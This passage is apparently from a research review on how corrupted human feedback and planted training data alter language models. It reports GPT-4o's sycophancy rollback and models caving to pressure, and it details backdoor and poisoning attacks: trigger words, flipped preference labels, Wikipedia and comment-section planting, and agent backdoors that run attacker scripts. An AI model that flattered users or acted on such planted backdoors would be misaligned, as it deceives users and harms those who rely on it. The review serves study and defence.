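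A smaller gap does little harm by itself. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and a developer who trains with a KL penalty can make up for halved scores by halving the penalty. But when a fraction $s$ of labels is flipped, each vote on a close pair carries only about $(1-2s)^2$ as much information, so a developer needs roughly 1.6 times as many comparisons to detect the same preference with 10% of labels flipped, and about six times as many with 30%. If the dataset doesn't grow, the reward model gets more of the order wrong. At 10% corruption, Wu's small model disagreed with its uncorrupted counterpart on 11% of the test pairs, although most of those changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The correlation between a reply's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

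To test the effect on optimisation, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. He used the reward model trained on the original labels to give the gold score, which rose by 0.335 when that model picked the replies. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%, even though the proxy score kept rising with N, the number of replies to choose from.

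The result at 50% is less alarming than it looks, because labels randomly flipped half the time contain no information, and the highest of N scores rises with N whatever the scores mean. The gold model is also a weak stand-in for the truth, because it too was trained on HH-RLHF, including its mistakes and biases. The experiment therefore measures how much of what models learn from HH-RLHF survives the flipping, but not whether what they learn is good. Still, the gain disappeared without turning negative, whereas in the earlier example with planted ratings it did turn negative.

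### Random errors and shared errors

Other researchers have concluded that reward models cope well with noise. Wu himself cites earlier work in which they withstood random flipping of up to 30% or 40% of labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report more striking results for ratings on a scale. Raters marked each pair from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), and the reward model learned the cut-off points between levels along with the scores. The team corrupted the training labels either by moving them one level up or down at random or by replacing them with a random level. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test. The last column, calculated from the seven-level scale, shows how many of the original preferences random replacement reverses.

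| Labels corrupted | Accuracy, moved one level | Accuracy, replaced at random | Preferences reversed by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 43% |

Accuracy held up when every label was one level off, but this kind of noise can't reverse a preference, because a label of +1 becomes 0 or +2, never −1. Afsharrad and colleagues call it a systematic shift and compare it to raters who misjudge the strength of their preferences. But the shifts go up as often as down, so they average out. A rater who always erred in the same direction would be a harder test.

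Random replacement reverses fewer preferences than the percentage of replaced labels suggests, because three of the seven levels still point the right way. Replacing half the labels reverses about as many preferences as Wu's 20% condition. Accuracy fell by nearly nine points in Afsharrad and colleagues' study and by 2.5 in Wu's small model. The two studies used different tests and different amounts of data. Afsharrad and colleagues trained on 8,677 comparisons, which leaves far fewer good labels to offset the bad ones. They describe performance at 25% corruption as equal to the clean baseline, which is true on a second test, RM-Bench, but performance on RewardBench was four points lower.

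Reward models can learn well despite a good deal of random error if they have enough data, but more data doesn't correct an error that raters share. Suppose raters respond to quality but also give any longer reply a bonus of 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If reply A is better than B by 0.3 but B is longer, the raters act as if B were ahead by 0.2, and 55% of them choose B. A might win a majority of ten ratings by luck, but B will almost always win a majority of 10,000, so collecting more ratings makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

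Shared habits have the most influence when two replies seem equally good, and Wu found that errors on such pairs do the most damage. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels changed the small model's choice on 20% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the widest margins changed its choice on 23%, and flipping the 30% with the narrowest margins changed it on 40%, close to the 44% for labels with no information.

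This is surprising, because a single wrong label changes the scores more when the right answer is clear. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close calls, since it soon ranks the easy pairs correctly and they stop affecting its scores. That is plausible, but he did not test it separately. The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, in which a third of the labels were wrong, mostly on close pairs, and did little harm. Their errors were random, though, so slightly more than half of the labels on any close pair would still tend to be right. Wu reversed every close call, which left no correct labels on those pairs to offset the errors. Ordinary raters probably fall in between, because they settle close calls partly by chance and partly by shared habit. A hostile rater could reverse close calls on purpose.

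The percentage of bad labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage. If the UltraFeedback bug had changed nearly half of the preferences at random, the data would have been almost useless. If it mainly changed preferences between responses of similar quality, the harm depends on whether it favoured some kind of response. Training methods that correct for noise have the same problem, because they usually have to assume a pattern for the errors.

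Better rating forms can prevent some of these errors. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" button, so that developers can drop records marked that way. With a scale like the one Afsharrad and colleagues used, raters can also mark two replies as equal instead of guessing. In their comparison, a model trained on the full scale made 282 errors on RewardBench, while one trained only on which reply was better made 433.

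### Raters who use chatbots

Chatbots are a new source of shared errors among raters. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen signs that workers were using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. The paper also cites a finding that 34% of Prolific participants admit to using language models on open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

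The 44 researchers mostly identified suspect answers by their writing style or an unusually fast finish. Five used automated detectors, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable for this purpose. Most researchers deleted the suspect answers, but about one in seven reported keeping some in the dataset without marking them.

These figures concern written answers, so they apply most directly to the example answers that developers buy for fine-tuning. They don't show how many raters ask a chatbot which of two replies is better, and a click leaves no writing style to examine. But if 40 of the 100 raters in the earlier example consulted the same chatbot and it chose B, B would win just as it did with 40 saboteurs, even though nobody meant any harm and each of them might have believed the chatbot was more careful than they were.

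A chatbot may not give an independent opinion either. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between replies, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other. Nine almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false account in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu applied mild pressure, saying that the other reply was much better and asking the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error spoiled the test for two.) A rater who tells a chatbot which reply they prefer is therefore likely to get agreement.

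There is little public evidence on how the vendors who supply raters check for any of this. Lambert's account of buyers expecting to throw away much of the early batches suggests that buyers find problems, but it doesn't show which ones they miss. Common screening looks for bots and people with poor records, which may not be enough. Wu's participants missed 91% of the swaps, even though Wu admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% and checked for automated responses.

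### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can supply biased ratings on a far larger scale than paid raters, even when they are not careless. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too quick to flatter people and agree with them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Within days, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

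OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to rate agreement highly. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, including changes to the model's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

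The company called this an early assessment. Neither statement includes an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not prevent the release. The model generally did well on automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But such tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users who reward flattery in training will also reward it in the test, so the test was poorly suited to catching the problem. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from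 users, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

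## What can a hostile minority of raters achieve?

The users whose ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic were probably giving their honest opinions. A rater who wants to corrupt a model can do more with far fewer votes by choosing which prompts to lie about. In the earlier example with 100 raters, saboteurs needed a third of the votes to force a tie, because each false vote for B competed with honest votes for A. Suppose instead that a dataset contains 100,000 comparisons and an attacker supplies 500 of them, all about a kind of prompt that nobody else has rated. Only 0.5% of the dataset is contaminated, but the attacker's votes are the sole evidence on those prompts.

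In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger phrase to some prompts and votes for the harmful answer each time. Honest prompts don't contain the trigger, so nothing in the honest data directly contradicts these votes. A model can fit both sets of votes by behaving well unless the phrase appears.

### From a false vote to a changed model

If the developer uses a separate reward model, an attack through false votes has to work in two rounds of training. The reward model must learn to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and reinforcement learning must then teach the language model to write them. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), can reinforce only the answers the language model writes during training. If the language model refuses a harmful request 9,999 times in 10,000, there will almost never be a harmful answer for PPO to reinforce, however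 high its score would have been.

DPO doesn't depend on this search, because each poisoned record already contains the text of the harmful answer.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has 42,537 comparisons, and three models with 7 billion parameters each. In some records they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4 then rated how harmful the trained models' answers to triggered prompts were, from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 after five passes through the data:

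| Records poisoned | Picked at random | Picked for their effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The team did as much damage with 212 records chosen for their influence as with about 1,700 picked at random. To choose them, they needed a model they had already trained on the clean data. The most influential records also differed between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either.

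Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning than PPO, for which earlier attacks had needed to poison 3% to 4% of the data. Their own results make the comparison less clear, because DPO also needed about 4% when they poisoned records at random. It needed less only when they selected the records deliberately, and a similar kind of selection had not helped against PPO in the earlier work. They suspect that PPO's two rounds of training protect it, but they did not test this.

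*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison, using random poisoning of the same type of data. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO records gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. Poisoning even 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on the finished model.

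The attacks on DPO also grew stronger with more passes through the data and with a lower $\beta$, which controls how closely the model is held to its starting point. Attacks without a trigger were much weaker. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison 25% of the records, picked for their effect, to match random poisoning of 50%, and they call this impractical.

### The early attacks

Rando and Tramèr (2023) built the first universal backdoor of this kind, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They added a secret word, such as "SUDO", to the end of some prompts and flipped the labels to favour harmful answers. Anyone who typed the word could then get harmful answers on a wide range of subjects. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, this attack required poisoning 3% to 4% of the data.

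Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) objected in *RLHFPoison* that raters can usually only rank answers, and that an odd word in the prompts is easy to spot. Their own attack, RankPoison, only flips existing labels, to make a model write longer answers, which cost more because companies charge by the token. They flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons, then trained a reward model and a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when labels were flipped at random among records that favoured the shorter answer. RankPoison raised the average length from 63 tokens to 86. It also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, so a safety test might not have raised much suspicion.

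The smallest successful share of poisoned data in this early work was 0.3%, reported by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (the first author is not the Wu who wrote *Aligning to Illusions*). They took the response that a clean reward model scored lowest and tried to make the poisoned model score it above others. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model and 30,000 safety comparisons, flipping about 90 labels achieved 100% success. The dataset contained many identical responses, so the attackers could find and flip a cluster of comparisons that were all relevant to their target. They ran this experiment only once because of the resources it required.

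The attack also affected the finished system. After reinforcement learning, a language model that had chosen the target response less than 1% of the time chose it 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped, and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped. Wu and colleagues had less success in other domains. On two of three simulated robots, flipping 10% of the labels succeeded only slightly more than half the time.

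Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, found that the same attack affected models very differently. They used DPO on 21 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and tried to make each one mention a particular name or subject (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) whenever a message ended with "What do you think?". They poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF, using another model to work the name into the chosen answers. Averaged over the four subjects, the attack raised the frequency of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The effect grew from 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to 78 in the largest, while in the Yi family the larger model resisted better.

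The curve fitted by Fu and colleagues suggests that a small amount of poison has a mild effect, although they infer from it that even a tiny amount can change a model dramatically. If the logarithms are natural, the curve predicts that the first 1% of poison raises the frequency with which Qwen-1.5-14b mentions Tesla only from 0.06% to 0.3%, with the steep rise coming at higher levels of poison. The curve is only a rough guide, since it predicts a frequency of about 6% at 3% poison, where the main experiment measured a rise of 65 percentage points.

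In another test, each prompt was labelled with a year: 2022 or 2023 for clean records, and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned ones, which favoured worse answers. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for the poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), although neither year appeared in the training data. Even a developer who found every trigger in the dataset would therefore miss some that worked.

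### How many false votes does the theory require?

According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), Nika and colleagues (2025) showed that the number of new comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset grows in proportion to the original data. This is consistent with attacks that need less than 1% of the data, because a fixed percentage also grows in proportion. An attack that needs 0.5% requires 212 records in a dataset of 42,537 and 5,000 in a dataset of a million. The percentage needed depends on how much honest data opposes the attacker and on whether the attacker adds votes or changes existing ones.

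Suppose 1,000 honest raters have compared A and B, with 750 choosing A, and an attacker wants the model to choose B nine times in ten. An attacker who can change existing votes must switch 650 from A to B. An attacker who can only add votes needs 6,500 more for B, because the 750 honest votes for A remain and must make up only a tenth of the total.

The difference comes from how hard each vote pulls on the scores. When the model gives A a 75% chance, a vote for A pulls with a strength of 0.25 and a vote for B pulls the other way with a strength of 0.75. Flipping a vote from A to B removes the first pull and adds the second, a total change of 1. The total is 1 whatever probability the model gives A. An added vote contributes only its own pull, which shrinks as the model comes to agree with it. Once the model gives B a 90% chance, another vote for B pulls with a strength of only 0.1.

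Yang and colleagues prove the same property for DPO in a simplified model, where each response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It gives a lower limit on the number of flips $F$ that an attacker needs in order to produce one particular model exactly:

$$F \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}.$$

Here $g^\dagger$ is the combined pull of the honest data and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured at the model the attacker wants. For training to settle at that model, the attacker has to cancel this pull, and each flip can cancel at most $2\beta$ of it. If the dataset doubles in size with the same mix of votes, the honest data pulls twice as hard and the minimum number of flips roughly doubles.

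A backdoor takes relatively few poisoned records because the honest data has little effect on how a model responds to triggered prompts, so attackers have little to counteract. It does have some effect, since a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will tend to refuse them even with an odd phrase attached. This is probably why the experiments needed hundreds of records and not a handful. Wu and colleagues' attack took few records for a related reason, which is that relatively few records bore on the target response, and by flipping those the attackers replaced honest evidence with false evidence.

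In a later paper on defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the same three researchers argue that label-flipping is a practical threat because the attacker doesn't have to insert many new pairs. But attackers can flip a vote only if the developer asked them for it or if they can alter the stored record. Altering the record may be easier than it sounds, because participants in *Aligning to Illusions* failed to notice 91% of swapped choices.

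The May 2026 attack is "efficient" in that it quickly finds a small set of labels to flip, taking well under a second on small datasets. Yang and colleagues tested it on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, flipping 7 of 50 labels in one case and 10 of 401 in another. They chose the flips first, defined the attacker's goal as whatever model those flips would produce, and then checked whether the method could recover them. Because a solution always existed, the tests don't show that an attacker could reach a goal chosen before the flips. The theory gives conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can reach a given goal. For real language models, the effect of a flip generally depends on the model's current parameters, so neither the attack nor the theory's guarantee carries over exactly.

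### Poison at more than one stage

Most of these experiments poisoned a single stage of post-training, but Sanderson and colleagues poisoned two. Their fine-tuning data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. In 90 of those refusals (2%), they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. This made the fine-tuned model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

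Preference training on honest comparisons, using DPO or PPO, then seemed to remove the backdoor, with attack success rates near zero in all four models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters). But on the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO records was enough to bring the backdoor back, with a 100% success rate.

Sanderson and colleagues compare this with putting the whole 1.5% into DPO, which gave 92.8%, and conclude that an attacker does better to split a fixed total percentage. Their percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, though. If the DPO stage used all 42,537 comparisons, the split attack took about 450 poisoned records and the concentrated one about 640, so splitting was more effective and needed fewer poisoned records. The proportions also mattered, since poisoning 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the DPO records gave only 60.8%.

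With PPO, neither attack worked alone, but the two together worked on the larger models. This is probably because the poisoned fine-tuning made the model produce harmful answers that PPO would otherwise rarely encounter, and the poisoned reward model then scored them highly. The exact PPO figures need some caution, because the paper attributes the grid of results for the combined attack to its smallest model, which it elsewhere describes as entirely resistant.

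The team's strong results came from using the same trigger at both stages. That requires a single attacker with access to both datasets, or two who have agreed on a phrase, although the team describes the result as collaboration between attackers who each look harmless alone. When each stage had its own trigger, as it would if the attackers had not coordinated, the attacks did not reinforce each other, and the later one dominated when both phrases appeared. An extra stage of clean DPO between fine-tuning and PPO suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor so thoroughly that poisoning the reward model could not restore it, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO.

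### Users as raters

Developers know less about their users than about their paid raters, and users write their own prompts. A user can therefore choose which subject to vote on and put a trigger in the prompt without access to a dataset. Wu and colleagues list several ways to multiply one person's votes, including fake accounts and malware that submits ratings from other people's devices. These methods all take money or effort, which limits the number of votes, but an attacker may still be able to submit enough for an attack to work.

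*LLM Hypnosis* by Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) is the clearest demonstration. In their experiments, a single user could only write prompts and vote answers up or down. When the developer later used those votes in preference tuning, the model became more likely to give the planted answers to other people with ordinary prompts. The researchers used this to insert false facts, make the model write code with security flaws and spread fake financial news. The attack worked because few honest votes counter a vote on an unusual subject, just as few counter a vote on a triggered prompt. It depends on the developer training on raw votes, and the researchers did not test it on a live commercial service.

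Public rankings of models also collect votes from strangers. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors compare two anonymous answers, and a statistical model like Bradley-Terry turns their votes into a ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that they could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, which removes the protection anonymity was supposed to give. In an offline simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change a model's rank. The simulation assumed that the site had no defences against automated voting, and the researchers worked with the site's developers to add some.

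Manipulated votes of this kind can mislead people who use the ranking to choose a model. They can also end up in a reward model, because the site's operators have published some of the votes for others to train on.

### When a program replaces the raters

For tasks where a program can check the answer, developers can train without preference data, so hostile raters cannot influence the training. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training reinforces the ones that did better than the rest of the group.

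The protection comes from the program, not from GRPO, which can work with scores from any source. A developer who uses GRPO with a reward model depends on raters again. Automatic checks also do not protect against poison in the fine-tuning examples or in the web text used for pretraining.

Decentralised training is an exception even when a program does the scoring. Computers that belong to different people write and share the answers, so a participant can contribute one that the model never wrote. Sanderson and colleagues report that *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that GRPO can be poisoned in this way. If the program checks only the final result, a correct solution with a planted sentence in the working would earn the full reward, and training would reinforce the sentence along with the solution.

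### How realistic is the threat?

The number of votes is not much of an obstacle. If a rater needs two minutes for each record, the attacks would take this much work:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Records | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: promote one response | Particular existing votes | 90 of 30,000 | 3 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: backdoor, records picked for effect | Prompts and votes, plus a model trained on clean data | 212 of 42,537 | 7 |
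| Sanderson and colleagues: backdoor in two stages | Fine-tuning examples, prompts and votes | About 450 | 15 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: backdoor, random records | Prompts and votes | About 1,700 of 42,537 | 57 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: no trigger | Particular existing votes | About 10,600 of 42,537 | 350 |
| Wang and colleagues: longer answers | Particular existing votes | About 16,500 of 330,000 | 550 |

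One person could do the first three in a fortnight of ordinary working days, and a few colluding raters could manage the others.

Getting access to the right records is a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues flipped the 90 labels that best served their attack, but a paid rater can label only the records they are given. If an attacker controls 5% of the raters and the developer distributes the comparisons at random, the attacker can expect to receive only four or five of those 90. RankPoison has the same problem because it selects the 5% of labels to flip from the whole dataset, so the attacker needs control over many more records than the attack changes. Backdoors need fewer votes but require control of the prompts. Some projects give raters this control by asking them to talk to the model before they rate it, and chatbot users always have it.

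It's also unclear how well the results transfer to the largest commercial models. The models that these researchers poisoned through preference data had at most about 14 billion parameters, and PoisonBench found such large differences between similar models that nobody could safely predict the result for a new one. Commercial developers also mix preference data from several sources and may train in more stages. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that clean later stages can suppress some earlier poison.

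In all of these studies, the researchers poisoned their own copies of the data. The GPT-4o update is the closest thing to a documented case outside the laboratory, although it involved no attacker and it is uncertain how much users' votes contributed. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, but sycophancy affected conversations of every kind. A backdoor that appears only after a particular phrase would be harder to notice, because ordinary users would not encounter it and so would not complain.

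## How much planted text does it take to corrupt a language model?

A developer can dismiss a dishonest rater but not the people who write the web pages in a pretraining corpus. However, a web author who wants to poison a model can't tell whether a crawler will copy the page, whether filters will keep it, or what training the model will receive afterwards.

### How a stranger's text gets into the corpus

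*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to plant content in training data. The first exploits public datasets that are only lists of web addresses, so each developer has to download the pages again. If a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and put different content at the old address. The second uses Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a complete copy of itself. An edit made just before the copying reaches an article can end up in the permanent copy, even if volunteers undo it minutes later. The team conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

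Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, a more ordinary route for planting text. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and replaced existing comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages. They then ran the pages through the software that produced Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

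| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The extracted text includes the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked addresses) | 28.8% |
| The page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

An attacker who commented on every page that allowed it would therefore reach about 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate may be too high, because the team never posted on live sites and could not count those that block automated comments. It also covers only one developer's filters. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a way to plant text, because browsers load them after the page itself and Common Crawl's stored copies don't include them.

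### Poison that survives later training

Planted text matters to users only if the finished chatbot still behaves differently after fine-tuning and preference training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data for fine-tuning and preference training (DPO). The planted documents imitated conversations with a chatbot, but not in the format the finished model would use.

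The study tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its own prompt (which may be confidential) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to make the model favour one product over another, or present a false claim as true, for all users.

The gibberish, prompt-repeating and false-preference attacks survived. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. In models with more than a billion parameters, the prompt-repeating attack leaked more text than a hand-written attack on a clean model. The attack on safety training failed, since the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving harmful answers takes more examples to learn,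 because their models often became incoherent when the trigger was present.

Zhang and colleagues then tried smaller amounts of poison with the gibberish attack, the strongest of the four. They got similar results at 0.01% and 0.1%, and the attack still clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens in 100 billion. They did not test the other three attacks at these levels.

They consider 0.1% realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled, so altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of the total. But in Dolma 3, where Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, the same attack would poison about 0.004% of them. Poisoning 0.1% of the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion tokens would take 15 billion poisoned tokens, far more than most attackers could place. If poisoning requires a fixed share of the corpus, larger corpora are safer.

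### A number or a share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents needed to corrupt a model barely changes with the size of the model or its training set, at least for simple backdoors. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. To separate the effect of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

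The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. An increase of 50 made the damage noticeable, and the team saw increases above 200. The damage still varied between models. In charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest.

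The explanation is probably the same as for backdoors in preference data, where honest records do little to oppose the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and fitted the success rate with

$$0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $k$ the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas would fit the results about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow.

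The results of Graf and colleagues allow a similar check on an attack without a trigger. They trained models on about 40 tokens per parameter, including a small share of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They then tested how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Multiplying each corpus by its poisoned share gives the number of planted tokens, and two of their models saw almost the same number at very different shares:

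| Parameters | Share of planted text | Planted tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

A tenfold gap in the share of planted text made little difference when the number of planted tokens was about the same. This is only suggestive, because the models also differ in size and each score is based on 60 test questions. The result also describes the models before fine-tuning, which removed most of the planted text's effect.

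The share does matter to an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned models with matched clean ones on ordinary text and found that the relative increase in perplexity was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. If training responded smoothly to poison, $a$ would be 2, because a small amount of poison would move the parameters a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ from their best values, and near those values the error grows with the square of the distance. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, $a$ can be below 1, so removing 99% of the poison can remove much less than 99% of the damage.

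### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues also tested whether backdoors fade. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and its success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

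A more direct correction worked faster. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples train against the behaviour the attacker planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would include them only by luck. The team did not test whether its backdoors survive realistic post-training.

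### Planting an action

An attacker who controlled an *agent*, a language model that can run commands on a computer, could do much more damage than one who made a model produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data, through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The attack aimed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model.

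The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that could appear in the victim's own requests, so the attacker would need to do nothing more after planting the documents. The table shows the share of roughly 1,000 test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

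| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues score the best of 32 tries because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But this measure can make a weak backdoor look strong. An average success rate of only about 8% per try can produce a score of 92.7%, and a rate of about 0.35% can produce a score of 10.5%.

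Clean post-training barely affected the strongest backdoor. With ordinary text as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary testing also revealed no problem. After pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of tries on test prompts with the trigger removed.

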